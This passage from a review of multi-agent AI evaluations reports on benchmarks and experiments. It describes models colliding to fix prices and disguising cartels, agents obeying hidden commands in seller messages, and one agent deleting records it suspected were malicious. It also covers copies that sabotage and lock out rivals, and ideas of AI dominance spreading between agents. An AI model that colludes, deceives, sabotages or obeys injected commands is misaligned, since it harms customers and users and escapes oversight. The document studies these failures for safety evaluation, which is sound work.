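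Cartels, broken truces and attempts to control a competitor's supplies require a rival, so results for them are hard to compare when the line-ups change. Opus 5 colluded in all six of its games and Opus 5.5 in none of its four. The change may come from Anthropic's training, but Opus 5.5 also had different potential partners, and a model can't form a cartel alone. Stronger evidence of a change in the model comes from Opus 5.5's reasoning, in which it considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. A tester could settle the matter by giving both models the same two opponents, as Melting Pot does with its held-out bots.

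The ranking does not show whether collusion is profitable, either. A successful cartel raises the income of all its members, so it may not move any of them up the ranking. A tester would have to compare games with and without a cartel, using the total earnings of all the agents to measure the gain and the prices customers paid to measure the harm.

### Is the model only playing a game?

On one view, a model that fixes prices in the Arena is simply playing well, just as a poker player who bluffs is not a liar in any sense that matters. The system prompt tells the agent that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count, and the customers are simulated, so nobody loses money when a refund never comes. Some people add that business owners exaggerate to suppliers every day, and that a model's operator, not the model, should decide how hard it bargains.

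The models' reasoning partly supports this objection. Before joining one cartel, Opus 4.8 checked whether the simulation allowed price coordination and concluded that the rules did not forbid it. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment to customers because the customers were simulated. Andon Labs accepts that models often use their awareness of the simulation as an excuse, and warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

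Fable 5 does not seem to have treated everything in the Arena as a game. It described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run it considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. If the model had thought that nothing counted, it would have had no reason to disguise the agreement or refuse the fraud. Andon Labs speculates that the model draws its lines according to how easily someone could detect an act rather than how much harm the act does.

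Models behaved differently under identical rules, which makes misconduct harder to attribute to the rules alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same kind of instruction and turned down collusion because it valued integrity more than short-term gains. GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest single-agent score, never lied, according to Andon Labs. The task therefore did not require misconduct, and a model could do well without it. Unlike Avalon, where the rules order players to deceive, the Arena measures how a model interprets an instruction to make money without stated limits, and companies will give agents many instructions like that.

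A model may still behave differently in a real shop than in a simulated one. A model that colludes because it has recognised a simulation might not do so when the customers are real. A model could also behave worse in a real market if it expected nobody to be watching. Opus 4.8 turned down one cartel because collusion was risky and probably against the rules, and Andon Labs concludes that its restraint seemed to come more from fear of consequences than from ethics.

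Rerunning the same line-up with an added prompt sentence that forbids price-fixing and false statements would be a simple way to narrow the gap. In another test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, an explicit instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model, according to TechRepublic. If the added sentence ended the cartels, the lesson would mostly be about how to write instructions, but if they continued, the "playing a game" defence would fail because the rules would now forbid them.

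Andon Labs has also moved some of its testing out of simulation. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents invent businesses and compete for real profits. The businesses listed include Santa Picked Up, a service with four sales and a loss of $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs, with two sales and a loss of $503. Because the money is real, the results can't be dismissed on the grounds that nothing was at stake. However, businesses this small and this different from one another have little reason to form a cartel, so the test cannot replace the Arena.

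### Markets with agents on both sides

The customers in the Arena follow a formula and almost always buy what is cheapest. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), from Microsoft researchers, simulates a market where AI assistants shop for people, so the buyers can make mistakes too. Assistant agents act for customers who want, for example, a restaurant meal or a home repair, and service agents act for the businesses. An assistant searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives offers and pays for one. The experiments used about 100 customers and 300 businesses.

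The researchers measured how much customers benefited as the value of what they bought minus the price they paid. With a perfect search tool that showed each assistant only the most suitable businesses, the best models came close to the highest possible benefit. Customers benefited less when search was more realistic, and less still as the assistants received more options. Most models wrote to only a few businesses, however many the search found.

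All the models strongly preferred the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as making a better offer did. In a real market, this bias would encourage businesses to invest in speed and neglect quality, and a customer's assistant would not notice the better offers it had missed.

A tester could discover this bias without a market by showing one assistant several offers in different orders. A market is needed to study how sellers would exploit it, but the businesses in this simulation do not adapt from one sale to the next. In the Arena, sellers change their strategy over a year but buyers follow a formula, so neither test covers a market in which both sides learn. The models in the Microsoft study date from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more thoroughly.

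Some businesses in *Magentic Marketplace* tried to manipulate the buyers by inventing awards and customer numbers or by hiding commands in their messages. Several models, including GPT-4o, sent all their customers' payments to the manipulative businesses when the messages contained hidden commands.

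## Security and privacy tests

In the Microsoft marketplace, an assistant that obeyed a hidden command sent its own customer's money to the wrong business. An assistant working in a group could also have passed the command on to other agents. Security tests for groups measure whether one compromised or deceived agent can harm the rest, and privacy tests measure whether information entrusted to one agent reaches others that do not need it. A security test of a single agent covers only that agent's actions and final answer, so it cannot detect either problem.

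### A review of 197 works

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed research on the security of groups of language-model agents. (SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a common label for reviews in computer security.) They searched the main conferences and scholarly indexes, followed citations in both directions and kept 197 works. They base their main conclusions on the 115 that had passed peer review or gathered at least ten citations. The other 82 are mostly newer and show where the field may be heading.

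In 44 of the 197 works, the main contribution is a security evaluation. Forty-two of these test an attack or a failure, and 16 of those also test a defence. The remaining two test privacy without any attacker. Twenty of the 44 works record complete runs and another 20 record individual agents' messages or actions, but only 18 of the 44 state exactly how many agents took part.

### What the group contributes

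An agent that obeys a malicious request in a group might have obeyed the same request alone. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish four ways in which interaction can bear on a security failure:

| Type of failure | What happens | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The failure is much the same with one agent | Compare the group with one agent |
| Amplified | One agent can fail this way, but the group makes the failure likelier, wider or longer-lasting | Compare the group with one agent |
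| Created by combination | Each part is harmless, and the harm appears only when agents put the parts together | Test the parts separately, then together |
| Possible only in a group | The failure concerns a relation between agents, such as collusion or a rigged vote | Keep the group and change that relation |

A security test of a single agent will find inherited failures, but it will underestimate amplified ones and miss those that need several agents. For example, several truthful reports can together lead a group to a false conclusion, even though checking each report would reveal nothing wrong.

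Of the 44 evaluations, 21 study failures that a single agent could also have, but only six of those 21 compare the group with a single agent. The other 15 show that an attack works on a group, but not whether using a group made the failure worse. As with team tasks, the comparison is fair only if the group and the single agent get the same resources.

Thirty-six evaluations, including some of the 21, study failures with no single-agent counterpart. To study these, a tester has to keep the group and change one relation within it, for instance by cutting the link between two agents. Twelve of the 36 do something like this.

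### TAMAS

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests groups of four agents in five settings: education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Each agent in a group has a different job. In the legal group, one researches the law, one analyses cases, one drafts documents and one checks compliance. The benchmark has 300 attack tasks, ten for each of six types of attack in each setting, and 100 harmless tasks that test whether the group can do its normal work. The harmful tools are simulated. An attack succeeds if the agents carry out the harmful action, which the researchers determined from records of tool use and a language model's reading of the run.

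They tested ten models in three arrangements. An orchestrator assigned the work, the agents took turns in a fixed order, or each agent chose who went next. These are the average success rates of the attacks across the ten models, calculated from the published results for AutoGen, one of the two frameworks in the study:

| Where the attack starts | Orchestrator | Fixed order | Agents choose |
|---|---|---|---|
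| The user's request (two types, averaged) | 80% | 79% | 75% |
| Information that the agents read | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| One compromised agent | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Two agents that contradict each other | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Colluding agents | 4% | 13% | 3% |

One compromised agent defeated the group in nearly half the cases, regardless of how the agents were arranged. Attacks through information that the agents read succeeded twice as often when the agents worked in a fixed order as when an orchestrator directed them. A test of a single agent could not have revealed this difference. But the arrangements also differ in their prompts and software, so the orchestrator may not be the only cause.

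The high rates for malicious requests are harder to interpret because TAMAS has no single-agent baseline. A single agent can also receive such a request, so the weakness may not be specific to multi-agent systems. The agents seldom refused. In one run, an agent noted that a request to delete all quiz records might be malicious, then deleted them.

The researchers instructed the agents to collude, so the collusion test measures how well they carried out a plan, not whether they would form one. Its low rates are therefore not evidence that the models resist collusion. Under the orchestrator, no model refused to take part, and the agents tried and failed in about 96% of cases. In several runs, one agent did its part but its partner did not, which lowered the score. Counting every run in which at least one agent performed the harmful action would have produced a higher rate.

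Changing the framework could affect safety more than changing how the agents were arranged. With agents taking turns in a fixed order, Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 14 out of 100 for safety in one framework, AutoGen, and 91 in the other, CrewAI, where it refused far more often. Most other models' scores changed much less. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

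### Two success rates of 60%

The attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed, is the most common security measure in the 44 evaluations. Thirteen calculate it themselves, but Yang and colleagues found that these thirteen do not all count the same event, so a rate of 60% in one benchmark may describe something different from 60% in another.

Suppose an attacker alters five messages in every run, and each receiving agent has a 60% chance of accepting its message, independently of the others. Measured per message, the attack's success rate is 60%. Measured per run, it is about 99% (1 − 0.4⁵) if one accepted message is enough to cause harm, but only about 8% (0.6⁵) if harm requires all five to be accepted.

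A second tester studies another group and also reports 60%, but as a share of runs. If one accepted message is enough to cause harm in that group, a 60% rate per run means that its agents accept only about 17% of the altered messages. The second group is therefore much more resistant than the first, even though the published figures are the same.

Yang and colleagues recommend naming the unit in the measure, as in "per-message", "per-agent" or "per-run" success rate, and stating exactly which event counts as a success. A single rate for the whole run does not show how far an attack got, because it gives the same score to an attack that fails at the first agent and one that spreads through four agents before a fifth blocks it. Only one of the 20 evaluations that record complete runs reports a map of which events depended on which others.

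A system can also have a low attack success rate because it is incompetent. In *ACIArena*, An, Li and colleagues (2026) put one malicious agent into each of six existing multi-agent systems and ran 1,356 test cases. Of these systems, CAMEL had the lowest attack success rates. When it ran on GPT-4o-mini, attempts to divert it from medical questions never succeeded, but it answered only about 7% of those questions correctly without an attack. An and colleagues conclude that it often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions for the same reason that it failed at its own work. Interpreting attack results therefore requires testing the same systems on harmless tasks.

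### Private information inside a group

An agent that books a medical appointment needs the patient's name and preferred times, but not the diagnosis. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, although its final confirmation revealed nothing improper.

Their benchmark has 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and company administration. A typical scenario gives the agents 29 sensitive items, of which the task needs three. The researchers ran each scenario on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker, which produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs. They counted a leak whenever an unneeded item appeared:

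| Where an unneeded item appeared | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% of runs | 27.2% of runs |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Checking only final answers would miss a leak in 41.7% of all runs, about three-fifths of the runs that had one, and would make the pair seem to protect privacy better than the single agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which leaked the least of the five models, leaked in 3.3% of its final answers and 28.1% of its runs' internal messages.

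Attacks made little difference in El Yagoubi and colleagues' main experiment. Messages between agents leaked private information in 69.3% of runs without an attacker and 66.3% of runs with a strong one, so most of the leakage seems to come from agents passing on more context than necessary. Their smaller check of four frameworks, also without attackers, found rates of only 28% to 35%. They attribute this gap to attacks, but the similar rates in the main experiment suggest that the scenarios or settings matter more.

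A "leak" here includes sharing an item with another agent in the same system, even if no outsider sees it. Such sharing may break a legal duty to share no more data than necessary, and it gives attackers another place to steal the data from, but it does not prove a breach. El Yagoubi and colleagues also warn that the coordinator received a more structured version of the task, which may account for some of the improvement in final answers. They tested only pairs of agents, running models that are now old.

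A filter that cleaned final answers cut leaks in those answers from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%. A prototype filter that cleaned messages and shared memory cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

### Negotiating with a secret

In AgentLeak, an agent can do its job without the private information. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks in which keeping a secret makes agreement harder. In each of its 200 negotiation tasks, three to seven agents, none of them an attacker, have up to ten rounds to agree on a proposal. In one task, four parties plan to add renewable energy to a power grid, and one of them secretly needs a quick deal because of an unannounced building project. The tasks would be solvable if everyone revealed everything.

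The researchers ran the tasks with and without telling the agents which facts to keep private:

| Model | Private facts leaked, not told | Private facts leaked, told | Agreement reached, not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 13.5% |

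(The abstract of MAGPIE gives 35.1% as GPT-5's rate with instructions, but the detailed results show that this is the rate without them.)

Telling the models what to protect reduced leaks only a little. Most leaks were hints rather than full disclosures. Even with these instructions, GPT-5 hinted at 20% of the private facts and fully revealed 5%. The two models that leaked most also reached agreement most often, which suggests a trade-off between privacy and completing the task. GPT-5 does not clearly fit this pattern, because it leaked least and its final proposals generally met the most requirements. But GPT-5 also judged both the leaks and the proposals, so its results would be more convincing with a different judge.

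MAGPIE's percentages are not directly comparable with AgentLeak's. MAGPIE reports the share of private facts that leaked, while AgentLeak reports the share of runs that leaked at least one unneeded item. With 26 unneeded items in a typical AgentLeak scenario, a 4.4% chance of leaking each one independently would produce a leak in about 69% of runs. In practice the items probably leak together, as in the medical record, but the calculation shows how much the unit of measurement can change the reported rate.

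*PiSAs* (2026) finds similar differences among four privacy benchmarks with more than one user. MAGPIE, for example, assigns a penalty to each secret but does not assess who may properly receive it. In another, MuPPET, no information moves between agents. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) surveys privacy research on agents and finds no benchmark that applies one privacy policy everywhere an agent handles data, such as databases, memory and messages to other agents.

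### Why the parts are hard to reuse

Of the 44 evaluations in the review, 31 identify some code, data or other material, but their parts are not interchangeable because each benchmark has its own format for tasks, attacks, run records and the program that decides whether an attack succeeded. Researchers who want to try one benchmark's attacks on another's agents usually have to write a converter and check that the converted attack still tests the same thing. Yang and colleagues did not count how often researchers do this.

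ACIArena gives agent systems, attacks and defences a common interface, so researchers can add a new one without rebuilding the rest. An and colleagues used it to test existing defences on several agent systems. Many defences that their developers had tried only on simplified groups of agents worked poorly, and one made some attacks succeed more often. When the researchers changed the agents' roles but kept the links between them the same, an attack that had almost always succeeded became largely ineffective. A result from one group may therefore not hold for a similar one, and testers need to be able to swap parts to find out. The tests are still expensive, and An and colleagues write that the cost of running models kept them from testing GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

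### Groups whose members never change

In 42 of the 44 evaluations, the designers fix the set of agents before the run begins. The other two let agents create new ones, but only to a limited extent and under a single administrator. Ten of the 44 use deception games or negotiations, and many others use invented tasks with assigned roles.

A fixed group of agents makes experiments easier to control, but it excludes the moments when agents from different owners have to decide whom to trust. A newcomer may claim a false identity, or an agent may keep its access after its owner has left. Removing a compromised agent may not undo the harm, because its instructions can survive in shared memory or in agents it created. Yang and colleagues recommend tests in which separately managed agents join, work together and leave, with persistent memory and real services outside the group. Such tests could measure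 whether the group recovers after an attack. Existing evaluations examine recovery less directly than prevention or containment.

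## Controlled experiments on how agents influence one another

A security test sends an attack into a group of agents and records how far it gets. Agents can also harm one another's work without an attack, by crowding a shared resource, believing a false report or ignoring a true one. To find the causes, researchers run controlled experiments in which they change one condition, keep the rest the same and repeat the run many times.

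Anthropic's post on its 45 bug-hunting agents and its pricing game also reports several controlled experiments on how agents influence one another. One used 120 runs per model and another used 400, while a line-up in Vending-Bench Arena plays four to six games. Chance moves a result near 50% by about five points either way over 400 runs, but it can move the result by 40 points or more over five runs.

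### Copies that make the same choice

Anthropic argues that agents running the same model behave much more alike than people would in the same situation. In an early version of the game-building test, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to make something impressive, over half the agents built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects hit the same problems even though they could talk to one another.

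These observations come from a few runs, and Anthropic did not test people in the same situations, so the comparison with people is plausible but unmeasured.

Similar choices do the most damage when agents share a limited resource. In another experiment, agents managed jobs for a system with finite bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. As with the fishers' catches in GovSim, requesting more often can help one agent but hurts everyone when all of them do it.

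Anthropic suggests that a shared forum where agents can agree on rules might prevent such failures, depending on the agents' prompts and the model. It also expects agents in everyday use to vary more, since they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. Its experiments did not test this, because each group consisted of copies of one Claude model. A tester could have agents from several developers use the same queue and count the accepted jobs.

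### A thousand agents and one database

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a much larger group that did stay organised. Anthropic had 1,000 agents prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The agents had to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the proof and 47 smaller results from an earlier proof.

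The Russian-language article *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers reconstructed a proof of Fermat's theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a shared database. The lead first split the statements to be proved among groups of 16 or 17 agents. After about 27 minutes the team had proved three. Helpers judged 47 of the others too hard for the time available, so the lead set those aside and moved almost everyone to the remaining ten. The team proved all ten in about 70 minutes and then returned to the harder ones. One agent had estimated the chance of finishing the hardest statement at below 1%, but late in the run the lead assigned about 750 helpers to it, and they proved it by breaking it into 2,418 smaller tasks.

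The lead therefore acted on what helpers reported, but a pessimistic estimate from one of them did not stop the group. This was a single run with no comparison group. Anthropic's first computer-checked proof, in September, took dozens of agents 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens. The new team used a third as many tokens, and its proof was one-seventh as long. But the new team also had a newer model, different tools, and no researcher directing it, and it started with material from the first proof, so the savings cannot be credited to the larger group or to the database.

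When 100 agents shared one machine, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Giving each agent its own virtual machine solved the problem by removing the shared resource. The failed setup is therefore more informative than the successful run, which does not show that the agents had learned to share resources.

### Detecting a source that lies

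To measure how well agents judge what other agents tell them, Anthropic had a listener agent make 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. Four scouts reported on parts of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

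Suppose two scouts report that traffic on the northern road moves at 60 kilometres an hour and a third reports 20. The listener can't be certain who is wrong from one disagreement, but it should start to ignore the third scout if that scout keeps contradicting the others. Anthropic compared each model with a rule that trusts every scout and averages their reports, and with one that drops the liar as soon as two other scouts have contradicted it.

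As the lying scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' routing accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally came closer to the second rule. The tester changes only the rate of lying, so the lies must have caused the fall. But the scouts follow a script, so the test measures how well one agent judges its sources, not what happens when the liar is also a model and adapts to a suspicious listener.

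### Hidden profiles

A group can also fail when everyone is honest. In a "hidden profile" task, which psychologists developed to study human groups, the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong choice, and the facts that favour the right one are spread among the members. Suppose four agents must hire one of two candidates. All four know the same three points in favour of Ann, and each also knows one different point in favour of Ben. Each agent alone sees Ann ahead by three points to one, but if they pool what they know, Ben leads four to three.

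Anthropic gave groups of four agents such choices about hiring, investment and buying property. The agents discussed the options and then voted, and a group succeeded if most votes went to the better option. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents succeeded about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models succeeded 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, whichever model was used.

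The single-agent result shows that the models could weigh the facts, so the groups must have failed to share them or to act on them. The weaker groups did worse than the 50% expected by chance because the facts all their members had pointed to the wrong answer. Human groups show the same pattern. Members often don't mention what only they know, or stop arguing for it once the others seem to agree.

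*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports a related failure in teams where one member is better at the task than the others. The teams performed 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member, even when told who the expert was. They compromised between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did worse. If members weighted all views equally, an expert would have a quarter of the influence in a team of four and a tenth in a team of ten.

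Compromise also has the benefit of limiting the damage that a malicious member can do. Anthropic notes the same trade-off in its two experiments. An agent that trusts others less will catch more lies, but it will also dismiss the one colleague who knows the decisive fact. People handle this with institutions as well as judgement. Courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness, and the risk of losing a good reputation discourages lying. Agents in Anthropic's experiments have no reputation to lose, so giving them one would be a natural next condition to test.

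### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic based its experiment on conflict on something it had seen in real use. Three copies of one model each received an instruction to rewrite the same program in a new programming language. Each copy had a different target language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They had four hours. Anthropic ran this 120 times for each model and sorted the endings into four groups:

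- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent gave up.
- Truce: all three agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- Not settled: the conflict was still going on when the time ran out.

Copies of every model tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. In many of the truces, the agents apologised in writing, removed the harmful code they had written and asked for a human to step in.

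The 98% figure reflects only how runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force and later gave the others their access back, and Anthropic counted the result as a truce. To learn how much damage such a group does, a tester would also have to measure the sabotage before the truce. Anthropic concludes that willingness to cooperate does not simply rise with general ability, because a more capable model can also take forceful action sooner.

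Not every truce is what the users would want. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language made the program run fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. It won, and the other two dropped their instructions under a rule the agents had negotiated. This outcome is better than sabotage, but the agents settled a question that their users might have wanted to decide.

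With 120 runs each, the gap between Mythos 5 and the two older models is far too large to be chance. The cause is less clear, since the models' training differs in many ways. Anthropic also tested only groups made up of copies of the same model. A truce may be harder to reach between different models, which often failed to coordinate in Hayler and colleagues' game even when they shared a goal. Another 120 runs, with Mythos 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 agents in the three seats, would settle the matter. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the experiment, because Anthropic published its results in a post and not as a benchmark that others can run.

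Based on this experiment, Anderson expects that as training makes agents more eager to finish their tasks, small mistakes in instructions will cause surprising conflicts, even among agents that are supposed to cooperate.

### When the group behaves worse than the model alone

In the conflict experiment, the instructions set the agents against one another. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead studied groups with a common goal in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They asked whether such groups follow their developer's ethical rules as well as a single agent does.

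They wrote 12 tasks in which the more profitable solution is usually the less ethical one. Ten are based on cases in which a US federal agency acted against a company, and in each a consultancy proposes a plan to a client. In the other two, a team writes software. One program recommends news articles, and false articles attract more views. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

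Shen and colleagues gave each task to a single agent and to an organisation of agents running the same model. In the consultancy, managers, specialists and interns emailed one another. In the software team, a project manager divided the work among programmers, who approved one another's changes. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations scored higher than the single agent on business results and lower on ethics in every task.

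Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) describes the result for a bank that wanted to earn more from new loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, which it considered predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. The multi-agent organisation planned a campaign in stages aimed at people in low-income areas. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the organisation scored 0.8 and 0.35.

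A single agent can get a perfect ethics score by refusing, so the gap might exist only because single agents refuse more often. When Shen and colleagues left out the refusals, the single agent's lead on the original seven-point ethics scale fell from 2.92 points to 2.27, so refusals explain about a fifth of it. They also checked the language model that graded the proposals by having people rate 74 of them. These raters too scored the single agents higher, at 0.72 on average against 0.38 for the organisations. They were not experts in ethics, and their scores agreed only moderately with the model's (a correlation of 0.57). The software tasks don't need a judge, because a program can count the false articles and the missed cases of sepsis.

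### Why the organisations did worse

Shen and colleagues read the records of the runs and found two likely causes. The first is that the work was divided, so an agent that only searched the web or calculated profits did not consider whether the whole plan was acceptable, while a single agent saw the whole problem. In the news task, single agents usually added fixed safeguards against false articles, but the organisations' programs almost never had any.

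The second cause is how the agents treated objections. Some consultants raised ethical concerns by email, but colleagues busy with their own parts ignored these consultants and then left them out of later emails, so the agent that wrote the final proposal was less likely to hear from them. In the software team, a programmer who had written a balanced method for ranking articles approved a colleague's plan to maximise false ones. Reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the change. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may make agents less careful, because each assumes someone else is watching for problems.

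Only the second cause involves agents influencing one another. An agent with a narrow role might neglect ethics even if no other agent sent it messages. Testers could separate the two causes by giving one agent the narrow tasks one at a time, with no other agents involved, and combining the results.

The researchers also varied the organisation. Across 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, the hierarchy and the connections between agents made little difference. The model mattered far more:

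| Setting | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 | Business gap, Opus 4.1 | Business gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

The table shows the organisation's score minus the single agent's. With Opus 4.5, both this gap and the business advantage almost disappeared in two of the three settings. In the news task, Opus 4.5 made single agents and organisations more cautious by the same amount, so the gap did not change. A developer who tested only single agents would have seen an improvement there but missed that the organisation still lagged behind.

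Sonnet 4 showed a gap about as large as Opus 4.1's, but the two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without colleagues. GPT-5 mini's organisations did poor work because the agents often could not send emails in the right format. The results therefore show only that some models behave worse in organisations, which is all Shen and colleagues claim. They have published their prompts, code and graders, so anyone can run the tasks on the models of late 2026.

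### Ideas that spread from agent to agent

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied persuasive messages that spread between agents. They call an idea a mind virus if an agent that adopts it goes on to pass it to others. In earlier work on self-spreading attacks, software often copied the text automatically, but in this study agents had to accept the idea and choose to pass it on.

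Their first setting is a team of six agents writing software. The researchers put the idea into one agent's instructions and allowed that agent only to send messages. They tested four ideas: concern for whales, concern for the welfare of AI systems, the dominance of one country, and the dominance of AI over people. A language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions, and the researchers kept the versions that spread furthest. At the end of each run, another model read every agent's notes and counted an agent as infected only if its notes clearly argued for the idea.

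The idea of AI dominance spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The harmless ideas spread more widely. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents abandoned their task and started writing software for translating whale calls. When the first agent could reach only one other agent, which would have to pass the idea on, the idea usually stopped there.

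The second setting tests whether an idea can survive many such steps. Two agents exchange messages, and then each loses its memory of the conversation and keeps only its files. The newly infected agents then meet new partners, and this repeats for up to ten steps. If an infected agent passes the idea to a partner with probability p, the idea spreads through a large population when each infected agent meets more than 1/p others. With messages that asked agents to do something, such as create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, p averaged about 50%, so each infected agent would have to meet more than two others for the idea to spread.

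Agents that wrote the message into the file that sets their own instructions infected their next partner 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that stored it elsewhere. The rate was lower for the second group mostly because those agents ignored the message after restarting. Testers can therefore measure the risk of letting agents edit their own instructions by changing only that permission.

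Ideas also changed as they spread. After several steps, a message about American dominance had become one about the agents' operating system. It still spread as well as before, but it had lost its political content.

Resistance in one setting did not always carry over to the other. GPT-5.4 resisted the idea of AI dominance in the software team, but in the chain of pairs it was about as easy to infect with requests for action as Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 was immune in the chain too. It removed the message from its own file and warned its partner. Agents with a task to do spread the messages less, mainly because they got distracted and forgot.

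Adding a short warning about ideas that try to spread themselves to an agent's instructions stopped almost all infections. The warning still worked when the researchers searched for messages that could get past it, and some warned agents persuaded their infected partners to delete the message. This fits Anthropic's conclusion from tests with lying sources that every model it tested understands in the abstract that sources have their own interests, but does not act on that knowledge unless something prompts it to. If so, a sentence in the prompt can change the result of such a test, and testers have to report whether the agents were given one.

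Finally, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and tried to spread their messages through posts. The method that had worked in pairs failed. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the idea. The researchers also searched the real Moltbook and found several attempts to spread messages, but none was very successful. They conclude that the risk is real but limited at present. Anderson cautions that realistic spread may be hard to simulate, because the researchers searched for messages that spread in small laboratory groups, and these may differ from the ideas that would emerge among thousands of agents from different developers.

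## Long-running trials and real incidents

A controlled experiment can only test for effects that its designers thought of. Some researchers instead leave a group of agents running in one setting for days or weeks, record everything and read the record afterwards. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a growing case for such "open-world evaluations", on the grounds that only long, varied settings resemble the workplaces where agents will operate. Accidents provide similar evidence. Agents have sometimes coordinated when nobody meant them to, and investigators have pieced together what happened. Long trials and accidents usually yield only one or a few cases, whereas Anthropic ran its conflict experiment 120 times per model.

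### Six agents on a live server

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes six agents set up with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging services. Each agent had its own virtual machine, which ran day and night, and a memory that lasted between conversations. It could use email, talk to its owner, other people and other agents on Discord, run any command on its machine and rewrite its own instructions. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers let strangers talk to the agents directly, against the advice of OpenClaw's developers, so their results apply to a weakly protected system.

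Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. They impersonated owners, invented emergencies and asked for private data. The paper describes eleven cases, most involving one agent and one person. In one, an agent refused to reveal a Social Security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it.

In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to compare notes with another agent, Flux, on Discord. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for posts by a second copy of itself and published its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash worked out the mistake but did not intervene, and Flux recovered after about six minutes. The researcher then told both agents to answer whatever the other posted and to add a question. They continued for about an hour before stopping on their own, and in that time they designed a coordination protocol that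 nobody had asked for.

Shapira and colleagues may go too far in describing Flux's confusion as a failure that only communication between agents can produce. Flux misread its own messages, so an agent alone in a channel might make the same mistake. A tester could check by running Flux without Ash.

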